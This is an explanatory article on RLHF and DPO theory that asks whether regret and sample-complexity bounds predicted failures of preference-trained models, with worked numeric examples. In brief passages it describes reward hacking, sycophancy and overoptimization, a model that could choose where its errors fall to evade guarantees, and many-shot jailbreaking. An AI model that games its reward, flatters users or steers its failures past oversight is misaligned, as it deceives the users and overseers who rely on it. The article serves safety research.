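# Has learning theory predicted the failures of preference-trained language models?

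## How models are trained on preferences, and what the theorems assume

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one fragment (a "token") at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Pre-training, the first and longest phase of its training, fits these probabilities to an enormous body of existing text. The resulting model is good at continuing text but poor at answering questions. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, an online textbook, shows how Llama 3.1 405B, which had only pre-training, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output names George W. Bush, then discusses the governor of Florida, and ends by stating that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answers in two sentences.

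Preference optimization is one part of that further training. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then use many such comparisons to tune the model in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first fit a reward model, a network that scores any answer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the language model directly on the comparisons, with a single loss and no separate reward model.

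Since 2023, theorists have proved bounds on how close preference training can bring a model to the best possible one. Models trained this way also fail in known ways. Overoptimization means that the true quality of answers falls while the learned reward keeps rising. Sycophancy means agreeing with a user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong. Length bias means rewarding or writing longer answers than the content justifies. A bound holds only where its assumptions hold, so judging whether the theorems predicted these failures requires first knowing how the models are trained and what the theorems assume about that training.

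### From comparisons to a reward

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the usual pattern for RLHF in 2022. Developers first train a pre-trained model on good answers written by people. This produces the reference model, the starting point for preference optimization. Developers then sample two or more answers to each prompt and ask raters to rank them. A ranking of four answers adds six pairwise comparisons to the data.

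The next step turns comparisons into scores, and it needs a theory of how raters choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. Write $x$ for the prompt, $A$ and $B$ for two answers and $r(x,A)$ for the score, or reward, of answer $A$. The probability that a rater picks $B$ is then

$$P(B \succ A \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,B) - r(x,A)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If the two rewards are equal, raters split evenly. If $B$'s reward is higher by 1, about 73% of raters pick $B$; if it is higher by 3, about 95% do.

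Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the logistic formula by assuming that raters perceive rewards with noise. A rater perceives the true reward of each answer plus a random error, and picks the answer with the larger sum. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities follow the logistic formula exactly. A different error distribution would change the curve.

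Developers fit the reward model by choosing the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. For each comparison with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$ on prompt $x$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Suppose 731 of 1,000 raters pick $B$ over $A$. The best fit then scores $B$ higher than $A$ by $\log(731/269) \approx 1.00$. The data determine only this gap, so scores of 1 and 2 fit as well as scores of 11 and 12. More generally, adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted choice probabilities, even if the amount differs between prompts.

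### The penalty for drifting, and the best model under it

With a reward model in hand, developers could simply train the language model to produce the answer with the highest score. They hold it back with a KL penalty, a charge for drifting from the reference model. Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the drift between the tuned model $\pi$ and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

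It is zero when the two give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they part. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x))\big],$$

where $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the price of drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the charge. It keeps the tuned model near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

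This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The formula multiplies the reference probability of each answer by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, then divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one.

For example, suppose the reference model gives answer $A$ with probability 0.8 and answer $B$ with probability 0.2, and the rewards are 1 for $A$ and 2 for $B$. At $\beta = 0.5$ the weights are $0.8 \times e^{2} = 5.91$ and $0.2 \times e^{4} = 10.92$. They sum to 16.83, so the tuned model gives $A$ with probability 0.35 and $B$ with probability 0.65, and these probabilities change with $\beta$.

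| $\beta$ | Probability of $A$ | Probability of $B$ | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, no tuning | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 | 1.61 |

At $\beta = 0.5$, the mixture is the best choice. It has an average reward of 1.65 and a penalty of 0.24, for a net of 1.41. Leaving the model unchanged gives an average reward of 1.20 with no penalty. Always answering $B$ gives a reward of 2 with a penalty of 0.80, for a net of about 1.20.

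No one can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. Developers instead approximate the solution by reinforcement learning, traditionally with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model writes answers and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then subtracts the KL penalty from the scores and shifts probability toward the answers that did well.

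### DPO: the same solution read backwards

Rafailov and colleagues saw that one can solve the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The reward of an answer is thus $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable tuning has made it, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model only the gap between two rewards matters, so the intractable $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a formula for raters' choices with no reward model in it, and one can fit it to comparisons directly. Write $h(y) = \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ for the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's tuned and reference probabilities. The DPO loss is then

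$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

In the two-answer example, DPO and RLHF arrive at the same model. DPO training starts from the reference model, where both ratios equal 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69, for every comparison. If 73% of the comparisons favour $B$, the loss reaches its minimum of 0.58 when the expression inside $\sigma$ equals 1. The mixture of 0.35 and 0.65 gives this value, since $0.5 \times \log(0.65/0.20) - 0.5 \times \log(0.35/0.80) = 1.00$.

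PPO and DPO produce the same policy if both reach their optimum and the Bradley-Terry model is true. Before they reach it, they behave differently, because PPO draws fresh answers from the model throughout training, while the DPO loss uses only the answers already in the data set.

### The vocabulary of the theorems

Learning theorists judge such a procedure by how much true reward its output loses. They call the model a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to answers. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) defines a learned policy's suboptimality as the best policy's average true reward minus the learned policy's. In the example, the best policy always answers $B$ and earns 2, while the tuned model earns 1.65, so its suboptimality is 0.35. This definition leaves out the KL penalty. Subtracting the penalty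 from each policy's reward would make the tuned model the best policy, with zero suboptimality, so it matters which definition a theorem uses.

Regret is the sum of the same loss over all rounds of learning. A system that loses 0.8 in the first round of comparisons, 0.5 in the second and 0.3 in the third has a regret of 1.6.

Sample complexity is the number of comparisons needed to bring the suboptimality below a chosen level. If the suboptimality is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, and 10,000 comparisons bring it down to 0.2, then bringing it down to 0.1 takes 40,000.

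Coverage describes how well the comparison data represent the answers that the tuned model will give. The usual measure is based on the ratio of an answer's probability under the tuned model to its probability in the data. If the data came from the reference model in the example, the ratio for $B$ is 0.65 over 0.20, or about 3.2. The ratio is infinite for an answer that the tuned model might give but that has zero probability in the data. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, distinguish global coverage, which requires a bound for every policy the training could produce, from partial coverage, which requires it only for the best policy. Some algorithms use pessimism, which means they score an answer by a low estimate of its reward when the data contain little about it.

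Realizability means that the class of functions that developers fit contains the true one. A reward model that can use only length and politeness violates this assumption if raters also care about accuracy. Such a failure is called misspecification, and it can involve assumptions about the raters as well as the reward. If half the raters want a short answer and half want a long one, the Bradley-Terry fit gives both answers the same score, just as it would if every rater were indifferent.

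### Five shared assumptions

Most of the theorems rest on the same five assumptions, though particular authors relax one or another.

1. There is one true reward. Zeng and colleagues spell out what this requires of the underlying preferences. They must be complete, so that any two answers are comparable, and transitive, so that whoever ranks $A$ above $B$ and $B$ above $C$ also ranks $A$ above $C$. Everyone's judgement must also reduce to the same score.

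2. Raters report that reward with logistic noise. They make mistakes, but the mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry curve: frequent when two answers are close in quality, rare when they are far apart, and never tilted toward one kind of answer.

3. The true reward is realizable. Zhu and colleagues assume for their main results that it is a weighted sum of fixed, known features of the prompt and answer, and that training has only to find the weights. They note in passing that InstructGPT's developers could train the features as well, and that they hold them fixed for simplicity.

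4. The data have coverage, global or partial.

5. The optimization is exact. In the work of Zhu and colleagues the learned policy picks whichever answer has the highest fitted score. The derivation of DPO likewise concerns the exact optimum, while an actual training run takes a limited number of steps and stops somewhere short of it.

Some of these assumptions are plainly false of people. Raheja and Pochhi point to cycles, in which raters prefer $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$ because a different quality decides each comparison, and to groups of raters who want different things. A theorem can still be useful despite this, since a bound can hold when its premises are slightly wrong. The noise assumption deserves more suspicion than its technical appearance suggests, because it treats every departure from the true reward as random error that more data will average away, and so leaves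 out errors that most raters share.

### What preference data do in current training

In 2022 the whole reinforcement learning stage optimised the learned reward. That stage now also includes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer and gives a fixed reward if it is right. In the RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, for example, a program can check the sum of all primes below 20 against the number 77, but it cannot check an explanation of opportunity cost in the same way because clarity and completeness are matters of judgement. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that rule-based and verifier-based rewards have become the dominant method for mathematical and logical reasoning.

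*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes RLVR across 21 training environments as the primary stage. A separate RLHF stage follows later to improve instruction-following, robustness and the quality of interaction. The same reward model, trained on human preference data, also supplied rewards during the earlier stage, so that stage did not rely only on verifiable rewards. The successor model, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), again went through both kinds of training. NVIDIA also trained a specialized "teacher" model for alignment and passed on its behaviour, along with that of other teachers, to the final model.

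Many reward models are now "generative", meaning they are language models that reason about an answer before judging it. They can still be trained with a loss of the Bradley-Terry form. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes such a judge, trained on curated preference pairs with a log-sigmoid loss like that of the older reward models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a larger change, replacing conventional reward models with a judge that follows written rubrics and using only a "minimal set" of human annotations.

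Lambert and the researcher Finbarr Timbers reviewed the published recipes in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. Lambert thought that some human preference data was probably still in use, but that synthetic data now had a much bigger role and reward models were no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. Timbers said that DPO had largely disappeared from the leading recipes. The theorems therefore apply to a smaller share of training than they did in 2023, mainly the open-ended prompts where no program can check the answer. That share still matters. Timbers also pointed to large gains from the RLHF stage of Nemotron 3 Super, and suspected that other developers had dropped their RLHF stages more because of fashion than because of careful experiments.

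## How to judge whether a theorem predicted a failure

In the older usage described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), a theory predicts a fact if nobody had verified it when the theory was constructed, and accommodates it if somebody had. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (Pizzochero and Ratti, 2026) describes how this criterion changed. Lakatos still used the date to identify predictions in 1970. Critics objected that when a fact was discovered doesn't affect how well it supports a theory, and in 1973 Zahar proposed asking whether the theory was built to fit the fact. For example, general relativity predicted that the sun would bend starlight, and observers later confirmed it. Their observations would have supported the theory less if Einstein had tuned it to produce that bending.

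A proof stays correct whatever a language model does, so the model's behaviour can only refute the claim that the theorem's assumptions describe that model. A prediction therefore consists of the theorem and this claim, and both need checking.

### Five questions

1. Was the theorem public before anyone observed the failure? This is cruder than Zahar's criterion, since a theorist can derive a known fact without having aimed at it. But readers can check a date more easily than a theorist's intentions, and only a theorem that came first could have warned anyone. The survey *State of the field* recommends presuming accommodation when the case is hard to tell, and adds that accommodation still gives a theory some support.

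2. Does the theorem imply which way behaviour will go? "Training may miss the best policy" is compatible with answers that become too blunt, too flattering or merely dull.

3. Do its assumptions hold in the system that failed? They need not hold exactly, but the conclusion has to survive the amount by which they are off. This is a common weak point. According to the blog post *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, reinforcement learning theory is "at odds with RL practice" because much of it rests on an extremely strong assumption about what the fitted functions can represent.

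4. Can anyone measure its quantities before training? Partial coverage, for example, depends on the best policy, which nobody has found yet. A developer cannot act on a condition that nobody can check.

5. Could the result have come out otherwise? The theorem and its assumptions together must rule out some behaviour. If rewards run from 0 to 2, a proof that the loss of reward is at most 5 rules out nothing.

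### Four grades

The answers lead to one of four grades.

| Grade | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Forecast | The answer to all five questions is yes, on evidence available before training. |
| Conditional warning | The theorem came first, implies a direction and rules something out. Before training, however, nobody could tell whether its assumptions held, or nobody could measure its quantities. |
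| Later explanation | The failure came first. The theorem implies its direction and rules something out, and its assumptions hold in the system that failed. |
| No bearing | The theorem implies no direction, or rules nothing out, or depends on assumptions so false of the system that its conclusion does not carry over. |

Each grade applies to a pair of one theorem and one failure, because the same theorem might explain a failure of RLHF after the fact and predict the same failure for a method that nobody has tried yet.

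### An invented theorem

Suppose that every prompt has two possible answers with the same content and the same true reward, one set out as a numbered list and the other in plain prose. Raters unknowingly add a constant bonus $b$ to the list. An imaginary theorist assumes that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that training reaches the exact optimum of the objective with the KL penalty. If the reference model writes lists with probability $p_0$, the tuned model writes them with a probability $p$ that satisfies

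$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{\,b/\beta}.$$

The proof takes one line. Dividing the exact solution for the list by the exact solution for the prose cancels $Z(x)$ and leaves only the gap in perceived reward, which is $b$.

Suppose a developer shows raters 1,000 such pairs, and they pick the list 55% of the time. Then $b = \log(55/45) \approx 0.20$. If the reference model writes lists 20% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of a list rise from 0.25 to $0.25 \times e^{2} \approx 1.85$, a probability of 65%. A rater preference five points above even has more than tripled the share of lists. The size of this effect is much less certain than its direction. The raters' 55% has a standard error of 1.6 points, and lowering or raising it by that much would change the share of lists to 49% or 78%.

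Suppose the theorist publishes the theorem in March, the developer trains the model in June and users start complaining about lists in September. The theorem came first and implies more lists. The developer can check whether the bonus is roughly constant across subjects and whether training comes close to the optimum, and can measure $b$ and $p_0$ in advance. The result could also have been different, since the list's share would have fallen to 3% if raters had picked it only 45% of the time. If the assumptions hold, this is a forecast. If lists had risen only to 25%, the theorem would have got the direction right but the size wrong.

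Small changes to the example change the grade. If the bonus appears only when raters are hurried, and no trial before training can reproduce it, the theorem is a conditional warning, because the developer knows only that lists will multiply if raters favour them. If the theorist publishes in November, the theorem is a later explanation. A weaker theorem, that for some raters the tuned model's share of lists differs from the reference model's, has no bearing, because an increase and a decrease would fit it equally well. The original theorem also has no bearing on a model rewarded only by programs that check answers, because no raters were involved.

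### Whether prediction is theory's job

A stricter reader would count only dated forecasts. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, come close to this position. They favour work that puts "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds", and they argue that deep learning theorists have little excuse for anything less, because experiments are cheap and researchers can record every weight and gradient. Their "decisive test" for a theory of scaling laws is whether theorists can use it to derive, from first principles, how fast a model's loss falls as its size, data and computing power grow. They say no theory can yet do this reliably in realistic settings. They can still point to successes. For example, theorists worked out how the learning rate should change with a network's width, so developers can now tune a small network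 and carry the setting over to a large one.

A strict standard protects against crediting theories that were fitted to known facts. But it also scores a theorem that described a danger and its conditions a year ahead at zero, the same as an unrelated theorem, merely because nobody could measure the conditions.

By a lenient standard, any proof that a failure can happen counts as a prediction. The best argument for this standard comes from security. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), argues that arguments from average behaviour "do not provide high assurance" if an attacker can force a model into rare but unsafe states. UK AISI's alignment team extends the point to the models themselves. Guarantees from learning theory usually allow a small share of errors and treat them as randomly distributed, but a sufficiently advanced model could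 choose where its errors fall. If an attacker or the model itself can bring about rare failures, proof that a failure is possible is reason enough to plan for it.

A method that provably fails in the worst case may still work well in ordinary use. The simplex method, for example, finds the best value of a linear function under linear constraints. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, recounts that Klee and Minty proved in 1972 that it takes exponential time on certain contrived problems. In practice it routinely solves problems with millions of variables. A lenient reader would have credited Klee and Minty with predicting a slowness that users almost never encountered. Worst-case proofs can also fail to separate good methods from bad ones. For every deterministic rule for managing a computer's cache (its small, fast memory), there is a sequence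 of requests in which each one is for data the cache doesn't hold, although some rules work much better than others on real requests. A proof that a failure is possible therefore earns the grade of conditional warning only if it also specifies the direction of the failure and the conditions under which it occurs.

Others reject the premise that theories should forecast. Epstein (2008), in *Why Model?*, lists sixteen reasons to build a model other than prediction. Epstein argues that plate tectonics explains earthquakes without predicting the time and place of the next one, and that electrostatics explains lightning without predicting where the next bolt will strike. One of the sixteen reasons, to bound outcomes to plausible ranges, is close to what a learning theorist does. Thompson and Derr (2009), in *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict*, reply that each of these explanations is "strong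 just insofar as it can make predictions". Plate tectonics does predict roughly where earthquakes happen. It can't predict the strength, place and time of a particular earthquake, but it can't explain those either. Thompson and Derr's argument is more convincing, and it suggests that a learning theorist should be expected to predict the direction in which a kind of model will go wrong, but not the exact answer it will give to a particular prompt.

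Many theorists would say that their job is to design algorithms. Szepesvári's (2021) lecture slides, *Large scale learning and planning in reinforcement learning*, list algorithm design as a goal alongside understanding what such algorithms "can and cannot do". Zhu and colleagues present their results as support for the existing success of RLHF and as a source of new ideas, in particular pessimism. Roughgarden lists three goals for the analysis of algorithms: to explain or predict performance, to rank algorithms and to develop new ones. Worst-case analysis predicts the performance of many complex algorithms poorly and gets a "middling grade" for ranking, but it has been extremely useful for invention and has led to thousands of new algorithms. A theorem can therefore be excellent even if it has no bearing on any observed failure. The four grades are for deciding whether to rely on theory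 to warn of the next failure, and they do not measure a theorem's overall worth.

### What the UK AI Security Institute wants from learning theory

UK AISI hopes theorists will produce indicators that predict failure, proofs of impossibility and new algorithms. It wrote its agenda for a funding programme, which it describes in *The Alignment Project*. The programme offered up to £1 million and has since closed to applications.

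The agenda also covers failures on inputs unlike those in training. These include the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned that A is B cannot infer that B is A, and many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests until the model complies too. UK AISI calls most current explanations of such failures "post-hoc stories", such as that the model relied on a brittle shortcut, and asks for "quantitative theories that could have predicted failure in advance". The shortcut explanation fails the fifth question because it fits almost any failure.

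Solving several of the research problems in UK AISI's agenda would produce theorems that better predict failures. UK AISI asks for the simplest settings in which a failure is the most probable result of training, which is a much stronger requirement than showing that the failure is possible. It also asks for a few measurable quantities that describe a training run well enough to forecast its outcome while developers can still intervene.

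For preference training, UK AISI proposes separating the updates in an RLHF run into those that raise true utility and those that raise only the learned reward, then bounding how far the two diverge over a long run. It says it knows of no earlier work on this problem. It also suggests training two reward models on different sets of features, and asks whether a sudden disagreement between them warns of reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developers wanted). Finally, it asks when the true reward can be recovered from the data a system will ever receive. If it can't, UK AISI would settle for upper and lower limits on the true reward that are tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions.

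UK AISI's alignment team writes that learning theory shows when training will come close to the optimum, "but only if everything is convex". Roughly, this means that the loss has no low points where training could get stuck short of the optimum. A neural network's loss is not convex. The team plans experiments to check that its theoretical results apply to real models.

### How such judgements go wrong

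Almost any theory can look good in hindsight. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) illustrated this in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* with a parody about two puzzles in neural networks, double descent and grokking. In double descent, the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as a network gets more parameters. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. Jeffares and van der Schaar rounded the networks' parameters, counted the prime numbers among them and found that the count tracked performance on new data in both cases, even though it is worthless as a theory. They recommend preregistration, in which researchers write down what they expect before running the experiment. For a theorem already in print, the nearest substitute is to ask what a careful reader would have expected when it was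 published.

Selection creates a similar problem. If five theorists guess independently and at random whether some behaviour will increase or decrease, there is a 97% chance that at least one is right. Someone who looks for a matching theorem after the failure will probably find one, so they should also count the theorems from the same period that implied the opposite.

A failure seen in a laboratory may never occur in a product. Jeffares and van der Schaar report that researchers have mostly produced grokking on small algorithmic data sets and have so far failed to find it in realistic conditions. Double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with scale. A theorem can predict the result of a small experiment, but it predicts the behavior of a commercial chatbot only if its assumptions also hold for the chatbot.

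Publication dates can also mislead. Belkin and colleagues named double descent in 2019, but Jeffares and van der Schaar note that other researchers had observed it earlier. Engineers may know about a fault for months before anyone writes about it, and theorists may discuss an idea in talks long before they publish a proof. Reference lists help establish the order. Zhu and colleagues, for example, cite overoptimization as something others had already observed.

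## What the regret and sample-complexity theorems say once numbers are put in

Much of the later theory builds on an analysis that Zhu and colleagues published in January 2023. They bounded the error of a fitted reward, gave an example in which training on that reward fails no matter how many comparisons developers collect, and proposed a more cautious algorithm that avoids the problem.

### The error of a fitted linear reward

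In the linear model of Zhu and colleagues, the true score of an answer $a$ to a prompt $x$ is $\theta^* \cdot \phi(x,a)$. The vector $\phi(x,a)$ contains $d$ fixed features, which in practice might be the numbers a pre-trained language model passes to its last layer, and $\theta^*$ contains their unknown weights. Maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting a reward model, gives an estimate $\hat\theta$ of these weights. The "greedy" policy then picks the answer with the highest fitted score, with no KL penalty.

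Write $u_i$ for the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison $i$. The error of the fit is

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[(\hat\theta - \theta^*)\cdot u_i\big]^2}.$$

This is the root-mean-square error in the fitted reward gap, over the $n$ pairs that raters compared. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$E \le \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

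where $C$ is an unspecified constant and $\gamma$ depends on the range of the scores. Four times as many features roughly double the bound.

The bound applies only to pairs like those in the data, so a reward model can satisfy it and still be badly wrong about an answer that raters rarely saw.

### An instance on which more data do not help

Zhu and colleagues construct an example to show how much damage this can do. It has one prompt, four possible answers and three features, with true weights of −1, 0.1 and 0.9. No answer uses the third feature, which is included only so that the weights sum to zero.

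| Answer | Features | True reward | Fitted reward after one unlucky choice | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −3.5 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | −3.6 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Answer 4 is the best. Raters compare answers 1 and 2 $n-1$ times, and answers 2 and 3 only once. Nobody compares answer 4 with anything, but this doesn't matter, because answer 4 differs from answer 3 only in the second feature, just as answer 1 differs from answer 2. The $n-1$ comparisons therefore give an accurate estimate of the second weight, about 0.1.

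The first weight, however, depends entirely on the one comparison between answers 2 and 3. Answer 3 is better by 1, so under the Bradley-Terry model the rater has a 27% chance of picking answer 2. If that happens, the first feature looks good, and a larger weight on it always fits the data better. The fitted weight therefore rises until the weight vector reaches the maximum length Zhu and colleagues allow. With their maximum of 2, the first weight comes out at about 1.36 instead of −1.

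Answer 1 now has a fitted reward of 1.46, the highest of the four, so the policy gives it every time. Its true reward is −0.9, which is 1.0 below the best. With a 27% chance of losing 1.0, the average loss is about 0.27. Zhu and colleagues use rougher estimates in their proof and state the result as a loss of at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1.

This depends on an odd way of collecting data. Raters compare answers 2 and 3, the pair that matters, only once, and as $n$ grows, every extra comparison is between answers 1 and 2. If raters compared answers 2 and 3 eleven times, the chance of a wrong majority would fall to about 5%. With 500 comparisons of that pair, just 1% of 50,000, the chance would be negligible.

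Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a general result of this kind. They keep each pair's share of the data fixed as $n$ grows. Their algorithm, which uses no pessimism, estimates the reward gap of each compared pair from how often each answer won, then combines these estimates to keep the variance low. Its loss shrinks exponentially in $n/H$, where $H$ measures difficulty by how close the other answers come to the best one.

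Chen and Tan also prove that some data sets don't contain enough information for any algorithm to reliably find the best answer. If raters never compare answers 2 and 3, the data are the same whether the first weight is −1 or +1. Answer 4 is best if the weight is −1 and answer 1 is best if it is +1, so every algorithm must fall short of the best answer in at least one case.

### The pessimistic repair

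Zhu and colleagues' cautious algorithm considers every weight vector that is reasonably compatible with the data. It rates each policy by the lowest average reward that any of these vectors gives it, then picks the policy with the highest rating. In effect, it subtracts a margin from each fitted score, with a larger margin for answers that the data cover poorly.

The last column of the table illustrates this for $n = 50{,}000$ with a simpler rule, which subtracts two standard errors from each answer's fitted advantage over answer 3. The scores of answers 1 and 2 depend on a single comparison, so their standard error is about 2.5 and their estimates fall far below zero. Answer 4, whose standard error is about 0.009, now has the highest estimate, so the policy picks it despite the unlucky choice.

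For the pessimistic policy, Zhu and colleagues prove that

$$\text{suboptimality} \le \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}} \times \kappa .$$

The coefficient $\kappa$ measures partial coverage. It is large when the average features of the best policy's answers differ from a fixed reference point, such as the most common features in the data, in a direction that the comparisons rarely test. For example, if the two differ by 1 in a single feature, and the mean squared difference in that feature between compared answers is 0.01, then $\kappa$ is 10. In the four-answer instance $\kappa$ is close to 1, so the guaranteed loss shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows. Zhu and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, no algorithm can achieve a loss of smaller order than $\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$.

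Developers cannot apply this algorithm directly to a reward model that is a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest substitutes, including the KL penalty, which also keeps the policy near answers that the data cover. They tested their algorithm only in simulation. On the four-answer instance, they ran 100 repetitions at each sample size. As the number of comparisons rose from 10 to 500, the error $E$ shrank and the pessimistic policy's loss fell toward zero, but the greedy policy continued to incur a loss.

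### An empty guarantee

Consider a reward model with 4,096 features, a common width for the last layer of a language model with seven or eight billion parameters. Developers fit its weights to 50,000 comparisons and want 95% confidence, so $\delta = 0.05$. The square root in the bound is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{4096 + 3.0}{50000}} \approx 0.29 .$$

An error of 0.29 in a reward gap would be small, but the bound also divides by $\gamma$, the slope of the logistic curve where it is flattest, because the proof assumes that slope for every pair. At a reward gap of $z$ the slope is $1/(2 + e^{z} + e^{-z})$. If two answers are equally good, the slope is ¼, and a small change in the gap noticeably changes how often raters pick each answer. At a gap of 10, raters pick the worse answer about once in 22,000 comparisons, so it is hard to tell a gap of 10 from a gap of 11 with 50,000 comparisons.

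The formal lemma of Zhu and colleagues contains a slip in this constant. If all scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, two answers' scores can differ by as much as $2R$, but the lemma as printed uses the slope at $R$. The proof in the appendix and the later theorem on nonlinear rewards both use $2R$. For $R = 5$, the printed lemma gives a $1/\gamma$ of about 150, while the correct value is about 22,000.

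The table shows the resulting bounds on $E$ with $C = 1$. The true gap and the fitted gap both lie between $-2R$ and $2R$, so the error cannot exceed $4R$.

| Scores lie within | Largest possible error | Bound with the printed constant | Bound with the corrected constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| ±2 | 8 | 2.7 | 16 |
| ±3 | 12 | 6.3 | 116 |
| ±5 | 20 | 43 | 6,300 |

For scores within ±5, both versions of the bound are vacuous because they allow errors larger than any that could occur. To bring the bound down to 1, developers would need about 93 million comparisons with the printed constant and 2 trillion with the corrected one. In the four-answer instance, if the cautious algorithm used the theorem's margin instead of two standard errors, it would also settle for answer 3 until it had about 50 million comparisons.

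A reward model can be good even when the bound on its error is empty. If the true gaps in the data all lie within ±2, the usual large-sample formula for maximum likelihood gives a typical error of only 0.6 to 0.9. Most of the difference between that figure and the bound arises because the proof has to allow for the worst case. A developer who wants to know a reward model's accuracy would learn far more from testing it on a few hundred comparisons held back from training than from the bound.

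The guarantee gets weaker still when developers train the features as well as the weights. Zhu and colleagues extend their lemma to such nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound includes a term that stays above zero even with infinite data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) remove this term in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They also say that many existing bounds can't be computed, because they depend on the unknown best parameters or on the complexity of the reward class. Their theorem requires the comparisons to carry information about every parameter. Each comparison gives information about only one direction in parameter space, so there must be at least as many comparisons as parameters. A reward model with billions of trainable parameters and 50,000 comparisons does not meet this requirement.

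### Regret when raters keep answering

The results so far assume that developers collect all their data before training. In online learning, they alternate between training and asking raters, and theorists bound the regret over $T$ rounds. The standard advice here is optimism, the reverse of pessimism. An optimistic algorithm gives uncertain answers a bonus so that the policy tries them and raters can judge them.

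Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that optimism isn't necessary when the objective includes a KL penalty. In each round, their algorithm draws one answer from the current policy and another from the reference model, asks a rater to choose between them, and refits the reward by maximum likelihood. The next policy exactly maximizes the penalized objective for the fitted reward. "Greedy" means that the algorithm uses the fitted reward without adjusting it for uncertainty, but the policy still gives a mixture of answers.

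Wu and colleagues assume that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that the true reward is among $N$ candidate functions. They subtract the KL penalty when they measure regret. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{regret}(T) = O\big(e^{1/\beta}\; D \,\log(NT/\delta)\big).$$

Here $D$ is the eluder dimension, roughly the number of times a new comparison can add information that the earlier ones did not provide. The regret grows only logarithmically in $T$, so the average regret per round quickly becomes small once $T$ is large enough to outweigh the other factors.

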